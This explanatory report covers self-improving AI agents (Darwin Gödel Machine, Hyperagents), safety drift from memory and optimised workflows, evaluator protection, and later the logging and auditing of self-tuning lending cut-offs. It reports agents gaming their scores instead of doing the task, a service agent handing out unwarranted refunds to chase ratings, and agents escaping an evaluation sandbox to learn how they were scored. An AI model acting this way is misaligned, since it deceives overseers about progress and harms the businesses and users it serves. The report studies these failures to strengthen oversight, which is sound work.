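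GEPA can rewrite prompts, but it cannot change the model's weights, the order of the steps, the examples or the scoring. People choose the scoring, and GEPA searches for prompts that score well, even if the scoring rewards failure. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model fail. The prompt it found still described the task correctly, but also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. A manager who read the prompt would probably find it odd but harmless, so reading an agent's instructions is not enough to predict their effect.

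*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a method that makes smaller changes. One role attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the results, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code, not a language model, then adds the entries to a playbook. To undo a lesson, someone can look for its entry, which is easier than finding the lesson in a prompt that a model has entirely rewritten.

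### An agent that edits its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The system starts with one coding agent, which has a frozen language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The chosen agent examines records of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

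After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026 because the underlying models are about two years old. The whole gain came from changes to the code around the models, such as viewing files a few lines at a time, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the system had not used. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

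Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents. The shop's change plan lets a new fraud model replace the old one only if it passes a test, so the plan would have stopped there. An archive lets engineers keep a worse version to build on without releasing it to customers.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which builds on this work, reports that an agent's score on coding tests does not match its potential for further self-improvement. Its method therefore rates an agent by the scores of its descendants. A person who approves a version based on its test results may know little about what later versions will be like.

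In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that some agents raised their scores by defeating the measurement instead of doing the task better. The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change.

### When the improvement procedure is editable too

The Darwin Gödel Machine still used a fixed prompt, written by people, with instructions for a model on how to analyse failures and describe the next change. It also relied on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at editing its own code, which is not true of an agent that gets better at writing poetry. In *Hyperagents* (2026), first released in March and revised in November, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made the improvement procedure itself editable.

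A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. A separate agent to improve the meta agent would itself have needed another agent to improve it, and so on. The meta agent started with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

The three systems leave different parts fixed:

| Part | GEPA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
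|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Tools, memory and workflow | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Fixed | Partly editable | Editable |
| Rule for choosing which version to build on | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except in one preliminary test |
| Evaluator and test tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The evaluator is the test or measure used to decide whether to keep a change an agent makes to itself. Zhang and colleagues did not let the hyperagents modify it, for safety, to prevent them from gaming it, and to make the runs comparable. People also set the number of rounds and a time limit for each.

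The rule for choosing a parent, the version to build on next, gives each version a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + children)

Here m is the average score of the three best versions, and children is the number of working versions a version has already produced. If m is 0.6, a version that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A version that scores 0.4 and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. The rule keeps the search from returning to the same few high-scoring versions.

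Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The median results on tasks held back for the final test were:

| Task | Starting agent | Best agent found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | 30.7%, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71% | 63%, an existing AI reviewer |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, a standard reward |
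| Grading solutions to olympiad mathematics | 0% | 64% | 67%, an existing AI grader |

The starting agent's zero scores exaggerate the progress. It failed at reviewing and grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The fair comparison is with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task by hand. That version scored 59% on paper reviewing and 0.348 on robot rewards, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. Hyperagents apparently did about as well without being adapted by hand.

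The grading experiment also tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved. The researchers froze meta agents that had developed while working on papers and robots, then gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader. They reached 63%, while the original meta agent had a median of zero. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave nearly the full benefit, while moving only the task agent gave little. But when hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those starting from scratch reached 61%, against 64% for those with earlier experience, so the experience mainly saved time.

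The hyperagents wrote programs to track their own scores and kept notes on what had worked, though no one had told them to. One agent was accepting 99% of papers, with an accuracy of 49%. A check that the system had written for itself detected the bias, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. Such notes could also help a person reviewing the agent. But the agent can edit its own memory and logging, so the reviewer also needs a record that the agent cannot change.

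### Letting agents choose what to build on

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing a parent. The system started by choosing at random. In every run, the agents soon replaced this with versions of a well-known method that favours high scores but gives extra weight to options it has rarely tried. These are the average scores on papers and robots:

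| Rule for choosing a parent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 |
| Written by people and fixed | 0.532 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that keeping this rule under human control reduces performance. The evaluator stayed fixed even in this test.

Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, models and evaluation were fixed. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Agents could use more computing in some rounds than in others, so comparing them by round does not account for differences in computing. The paper-review task measures agreement with past decisions rather than review quality, and the models may have remembered some public outcomes.

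All the agents ran in isolated containers without general internet access, and the researchers logged every change to the code. Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding the final test tasks stops the agents from learning the answers but not from gaming the score they train on. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that more capable systems may strain the present safeguards. Yet they name the evaluation and even the hardware as parts that later systems might modify. They argue that every system has some fixed boundary, and that their work moves it outward. People who rely on fixed limits can accept this argument, but they then need to decide which parts must stay fixed.

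### Changes that nobody intended

An agent can become less safe even if it never alters the evaluator. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

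In another experiment, they used software to search for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The best one had the model write three solutions and then combine them, which looks harmless. But when the request was harmful, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. The table includes the effect of a simple remedy for each problem:

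| What changed | Requests refused before | Requests refused after | With a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Optimised workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The remedy for memory was a sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The remedy for the workflow was an instruction to consider safety when combining answers. Both helped, but neither came close to restoring the original behaviour. The memory result comes from one agent and one model, so other agents may lose less of their original behaviour. Many of the harmful requests that the agent no longer refused still failed, but the share of all harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after the three rounds.

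Memory can also lead an agent to repeat actions that earned high ratings in the past, even when they are inappropriate for the new request. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. For example, an agent whose history showed high ratings for refunds might offer one to a customer who had not asked for it. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, but never did so without the memories. A reminder to think independently lowered the figure to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage this behavior, so the figures do not measure how often it would happen in practice.

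They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. In the preceding rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The rating had in effect become the agent's objective, and it did not account for what the refunds cost the shop.

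Even memories of harmless work can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With every model, the agents carried out more harmful requests than before on all three tests. On a web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

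Longer prompts can confuse a model, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether length was the cause. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, almost the same as without memories, so the content of the memories was responsible. The memories describe how to get things done, such as how to light a stove, and hardly ever when to refuse. Giving the agent more of them at once made it even less safe.

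A manager who reviewed these memories one by one would have found nothing wrong with any of them. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals as a possible remedy, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones.

### Protecting the evaluator

If an agent could edit the test that determines which of its changes are kept, people would lose the main evidence that the changes are good. The evaluator therefore has to run where the agent cannot modify it. The test data and records that the evaluator reads must also be out of the agent's reach, because even a sound test will give a wrong answer if the agent alters its inputs. Some Simplex controllers use this arrangement, running the monitor and the neural network in separate virtual machines.

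Isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Chen and colleagues discuss the incident without attributing it to self-modification. But an agent that edits its own code has at least as much to gain from learning how it is scored.

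A protected evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. The service agent in the refund simulation did not tamper with its ratings, so protecting them would not have helped. The shop would have had to include the cost of refunds in the measure or have someone check a random sample of conversations.

### Testing again after each change

People can infer little about the safety of an agent's sixtieth version from the safety of its first. After every change, a shop could test the agent on the same set of harmful and unreasonable requests and compare the results with those of the version people originally approved. Comparing only with the previous version would let small losses add up, as with the shop's fraud model.

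The number of test requests matters. Suppose an agent that used to refuse nearly everything now refuses 95% of harmful requests. The chance that it refuses all of them in a test, and so appears unchanged, is

10 requests: 0.95^10 ≈ 60%

100 requests: 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

Testing ten requests would almost certainly reveal a fall to 54%, but would usually miss the smaller fall. The test set also needs harmless requests, or the agent could pass by refusing everything.

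If the agent talks to 200 customers a day and writes a note after each conversation, testing every change with 100 requests would take 20,000 test conversations a day. The shop could instead collect the notes during the day without using them, test them together at night, and release them in the morning if the agent passes. This restores the pause before release that continuous learning removes, and lets the shop use a change plan. An agent that rewrites its tools during a task does not fit this schedule unless the shop discards the new tools when the task ends.

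### Going back to an earlier version

When a test fails, the shop needs an earlier version to return to. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allows this for code, and the small entries of *Agentic Context Engineering* would make it easier for instructions. But the shop has to restore the prompt, memory, tools and workflow together, because a restored prompt may rely on a tool that no longer works the same way.

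Deleting the cause of a problem is hard when an agent has copied what it learned elsewhere. Suppose the agent writes a note that refunds earn good ratings. It later summarises its notes, turns the summary into a rule and passes the rule to another agent. Deleting the original note leaves three copies of the lesson. Chen and colleagues found that most proposed remedies control what enters an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves and what it may do with that information, or contain the immediate damage. They found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad memory, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. A filter can block a bad reply but leave the memory that caused it in place, where it can affect later replies.

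Restoring a complete earlier version of the agent removes the need to search the agent for copies, but it also discards anything useful the agent has learned since. It cannot recover refunds the agent has already paid or erase lessons that other agents have stored.

### Approving new permissions

People can probably review every increase in what an agent is allowed to do, even though they cannot review every note it writes. The shop might let its agent rewrite its instructions freely but require a manager's approval before it is allowed to issue refunds, open customer records or install outside software. Such requests should be rare enough for a manager to read each one carefully. American bank regulators' guidance on models excludes agents, so a bank that wanted such a rule would have to write its own.

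Chen and colleagues argue that a change should not be approved for wider use just because it is useful. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent built a tool to find personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer data and later used it on medical data. The tool missed ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. A manager's approval should therefore name the data and the purpose as well as the tool.

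Outside software needs particular care. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular public projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7% of the time. When explicitly told to check for danger, it refused 69% of the time, still accepting nearly a third of the malicious projects.

Permissions also limit the damage from changes that tests miss. If a payment system that the agent cannot edit refuses any refund above $50 and caps total refunds at $1,000 a day, an agent that starts refunding every customer can lose the shop at most $1,000 that day. The limit works whether the fault is in the prompt, the memory, a tool or the workflow.

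### Pressure to open the evaluator

An evaluator that never changes becomes less useful as agents improve. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their hyperagents may have stopped improving because the tasks and evaluation were fixed, and they suggest letting both change along with the agents. This could well produce better agents, but it would also let agents write the tests they are judged by, which matters because tests, rollbacks and approvals all depend on someone being able to tell that a change has gone wrong. People could write the new tests themselves, which would be slower but would keep the agent from deciding what counts as an improvement.

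## Can anyone establish afterwards which threshold was in force?

People often learn that a system's change to its own settings went wrong when someone complains about a single decision. Suppose a lender's software gives each loan applicant a risk score between 0 and 1 and declines anyone who scores at or above a cut-off, which it recalculates every five minutes. At 10:02 on 12 March, an applicant scores 0.612. The cut-off is 0.608, so the software declines the loan. By 10:07 the cut-off is 0.615, and the same application would have succeeded. The applicant complains in June, when the lender has a new model and the cut-off is 0.590. A reviewer who ran the application through June's software would learn nothing about what happened in March.

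### What the lender has to keep

To explain the decision, the reviewer needs a record that the lender made at the time:

| What to keep | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Income 2,400 a month, one missed payment | A later correction changes the score |
| Model version | Scoring model 41 | A retrained model gives a different score |
| Policy version | Decline at or above the cut-off, with no manual review | Nobody knows what a score of 0.612 led to |
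| Cut-off | 0.608 | Nobody knows which side of the line the applicant was on |
| Data and code behind the cut-off | Repayments recorded in the 90 days to 10:00, program version 7 | Nobody can say why it was 0.608 |
| Time | 10:02:14 | Nobody can match the decision to the other records |

The lender should store the cut-off with each decision instead of working it out later from the time of the decision. If a new cut-off takes 30 seconds to reach every server, two servers can apply different cut-offs to applications that arrive together at 10:05. A new cut-off every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, which take up only about 105 megabytes at a kilobyte each. The data used to calculate the cut-offs take up more space, but the lender can keep one copy and record which part of it each calculation used.

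### Replaying a decision

An append-only log lets software add entries but not change or delete them. To correct a mistake, the lender adds a new entry that refers to the old one. Each entry can also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes after it. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the lender should regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor.

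The log is of little use if the data the model read have since changed, and many databases keep only the latest version of a fact. Suppose a credit bureau reported in February that the applicant had missed a payment, then withdrew the report on 20 March because the applicant had paid. In June the database shows a clean history, which gives a score of 0.550. To recover the score of 0.612, the lender has to store two timestamps with every fact: the event time, when something happened, and the recording time, when the lender's system learned of it. The reviewer can then ask for everything recorded by 10:02 on 12 March, which includes the report of the missed payment.

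Recalculating the cut-off needs the same care. Suppose 40 borrowers made repayments before 10:00 that reached the database only at 10:04. A reviewer who selects repayments by event time would include those 40 and might calculate a cut-off of 0.613, at which the applicant would have got the loan. The reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the lender had broken its own rule.

With both times on file, the reviewer can replay the decision by loading the data as they stood, running model 41 to check that it gives 0.612, and running the old threshold program to check that it gives 0.608. In this case the reviewer would also find that a false report had raised the applicant's score, which matters more than the five minutes.

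Replay can still fail. If the lender overwrote the old data, nobody can rerun the calculation. A program that uses random numbers repeats its result only if someone saved the number it started from, and language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

A lender that rents its model can also lose access to it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four language models in September 2025 and went back to them a year later. The providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The software used in 2025 had not recorded which model produced each response. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the only record of which OpenAI model had been requested was the code that sent the requests. A lender in this position has to rely on the output it saved at the time, and can't use it to find out what the model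 would have returned if the applicant had earned more.

### Testing whether a threshold is in the right place

A successful replay shows that the software followed its rule, but not that the rule was a good one. To justify moving the threshold to 0.608, the lender needs evidence about the people on either side of it. Banks already collect such evidence for their money-laundering controls, where software alerts an investigator when a customer's transactions cross a threshold.

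Banks check their alert thresholds with two tests. In an above-the-line test, the bank samples cases that only just triggered an alert and checks how many were really suspicious. A below-the-line test does the same for cases that only just failed to trigger one. According to Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios*, a bank can move the threshold in a test environment, have staff review the resulting alerts, and compare them with the reports of suspicious activity it has filed.

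Suppose a bank's software alerts when a customer deposits $8,000 or more in cash in a week. Investigators review 200 random customers from each of three bands, with these invented results:

| Weekly cash deposits | Customers in a quarter | Suspicious, out of 200 | Estimated suspicious customers | Reviews per suspicious customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000–9,000 (alerts now) | 1,200 | 24 | 144 | 8 |
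| $7,000–8,000 (no alert) | 3,000 | 16 | 240 | 12.5 |
| $6,000–7,000 (no alert) | 5,000 | 1 | 25 | 200 |

The bank is missing suspicious customers in the band just below the threshold. The above-the-line test alone would not show this, and would suggest that the threshold is fine, since 12% of the alerts just above it are worthwhile. Lowering the threshold to $7,000 would add 3,000 alerts a quarter and catch about 240 more suspicious customers. Lowering it further to $6,000 would add another 5,000 alerts and catch about 25 more. The estimate of 25 is rough, because it is based on one case in a sample of 200, which is consistent with up to about 140 in the whole band.

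The fraud-software company Sardine describes a team that finds a cluster of deposits just below its threshold, where customers have kept amounts low to avoid notice. Sardine advises testing again after every change, and the customers may well start depositing $6,900 instead.

These tests take a lot of staff time. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes them as part of the regular manual reviews that banks need because their rules can't adapt by themselves. The lender changes its cut-off 288 times a day and can't review 600 cases for each change. It could instead divide the whole range the cut-off covered during the quarter, say 0.58 to 0.64, into several bands and test each one. If applicants who score 0.61 repay often enough to be worth a loan, the cut-off should not have fallen below 0.61.

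An investigator can examine a deposit that triggered no alert, but a declined loan or a blocked payment leaves no outcome to check. To see how such loans turn out, the lender would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise decline.

### Logging duties in the EU

From December 2027, the AI Act's record-keeping rules for high-risk systems will cover the lender's credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify what data other systems must record.

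If the vendor's change plan lets the cut-off move between 0.55 and 0.65, a lender has a weak argument that it may log its decisions without the cut-offs. Without a record of each value, nobody could show that the cut-off stayed in that range, or identify a substantial modification if it didn't.

The company that provides the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must instead keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. For other users, six months is short, because a job applicant who complains after seven months could find that the employer has lawfully deleted the only record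 of the cut-off.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information the customer later received showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

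An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it had given each factor. To let the customer check these, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, all calculated by the same rule. That check suits a stable model, but if a model learns from every case, hardly any two applicants are scored by the same rule.

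The CJEU, by contrast, held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

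The words "actually applied" matter for a self-tuning system because an explanation based on June's model would describe a procedure that the lender did not apply in March. An account of how different data would have changed the result also depends on the cut-off. Suppose another 100 a month in income would have lowered the applicant's score from 0.612 to 0.606. That would have secured the loan at 10:02, when the cut-off was 0.608, but not under June's cut-off of 0.590. The judgment does not mention moving thresholds, but a lender that failed to record its cut-off would struggle to give this kind of explanation.

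This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU reads that broadly, and Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that a credit score counts if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The AI Act adds a right for some cases the GDPR misses, such as when a person makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for its main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must let people challenge the decision effectively. An applicant would struggle to do that without knowing that the cut-off had moved.

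### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The notice could therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning that the cut-off was 0.608 or that it rose five minutes later.

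A moving cut-off can still affect which reasons the lender gives. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history, and that group averages 30 and 24. The applicant is 10 points short on income and 9 on credit history, so the lender lists income first. If the cut-off moves over several months and the averages become 27 and 25, the gaps are 7 and 10, and the lender lists credit history first. A lender that uses this method needs a record of the averages as well as the cut-off.

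The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list the duty to give reasons among the main changes. But the amendments remove the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination if it harmed one group more than another.

### Whether the applicant has a complaint

The applicant declined at 10:02 probably has no legal claim to the cut-off of 10:07. American law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and the time of an application is not one of them. The case would be harder if the cut-off were usually stricter at night and one group applied mostly at night. Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, so it does not support a complaint based on that pattern alone. However, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,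 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. In the EU, the applicant could ask for a person to reconsider a fully automated refusal, and could reasonably cite the later cut-off.

Whether the treatment was fair is a separate question. A fixed cut-off also separates people who are almost identical, and someone who scores 0.609 against a cut-off of 0.608 is unlucky, but it treats people with the same score alike. The lender needs a reason to treat them differently at 10:02 and 10:07, such as new evidence about repayments. If chance variation in the data typically moves the calculated cut-off by 0.01, a change of 0.007 is not such evidence, and the applicant was refused the loan by chance.

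The lender could change its cut-off only when the evidence clearly supports a change. Each evening, it could also approve anyone it declined that day who would have passed at the day's most lenient cut-off. As with the shop's blocked payments, this should cost the lender little when the cut-offs are close to the right one. The lender can adopt either remedy more easily than an applicant can demand it, because an applicant who never learns of the later cut-off has no reason to ask.

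### Auditing a model that keeps changing

One person's complaint can't reveal whether a system treats a whole group worse. Auditors test for that, but their results describe the version they tested. New York City requires employers to commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the results can serve as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested whether an audit stays accurate for that long by having language models decide, in 248,400 requests over 13 months, how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university.

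Only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name after a year. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. The advantage of French names over White American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. The nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly when tested together, although no single change was significant under the strictest test. The study can't show whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

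Newer models also favoured elite founders, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who knew the old results and checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly disappeared.

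Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording the model version with every response. Repeating the audit depends on knowing that the model has changed. Providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider promised six months' notice but gave three.

Comparing versions directly can also understate the effect of an update. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that ran an updated model and the original on the same cases to measure how updating had changed the gap in error rates between two groups. Suppose the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 percentage points. By chance, a sample will nearly always show some gap in the original too, in one direction or the other. The audit measures only the size of the gap, not its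 direction, so these errors don't cancel out. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, they average about 2 points, and the audit reports an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over more periods makes the result look more precise but doesn't correct it.

The choice of statistical method can then change the verdict. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits of simulated models and calculated the margin of error in two standard ways from the same data:

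| | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 4% | 10% |

The basic method gave five times as many verdicts, so a company that wanted a clear answer would prefer it. But 13 of its wrong verdicts were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not, which could persuade the company to stop looking. Ceross and Zhu also note that two versions can agree on every case in a sample and still differ elsewhere, so only the model's records can establish that nothing changed.

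Another approach is to audit the next version before the company adopts it. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a company that tells the auditor which kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor measures the difference between two groups' approval rates under the current model, then looks for candidates that would produce the same difference. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, it could switch to any candidate with a 10-point gap and the audit result would still hold. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor can identify all such candidates, to a chosen accuracy, when their number is finite. But a candidate can keep the gap at 10 points and still decline different people, so someone who was refused a loan because of the switch would still need a record of the individual decision.

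A changing cut-off is easier to audit than a changing model. An auditor with the lender's stored scores can calculate the approval rates for men and women at each of the 288 cut-offs the lender used in a day, without running the model again. If the lender kept only its approvals and refusals, the auditor can calculate the day's overall gap between men and women but can't tell which cut-offs caused it.
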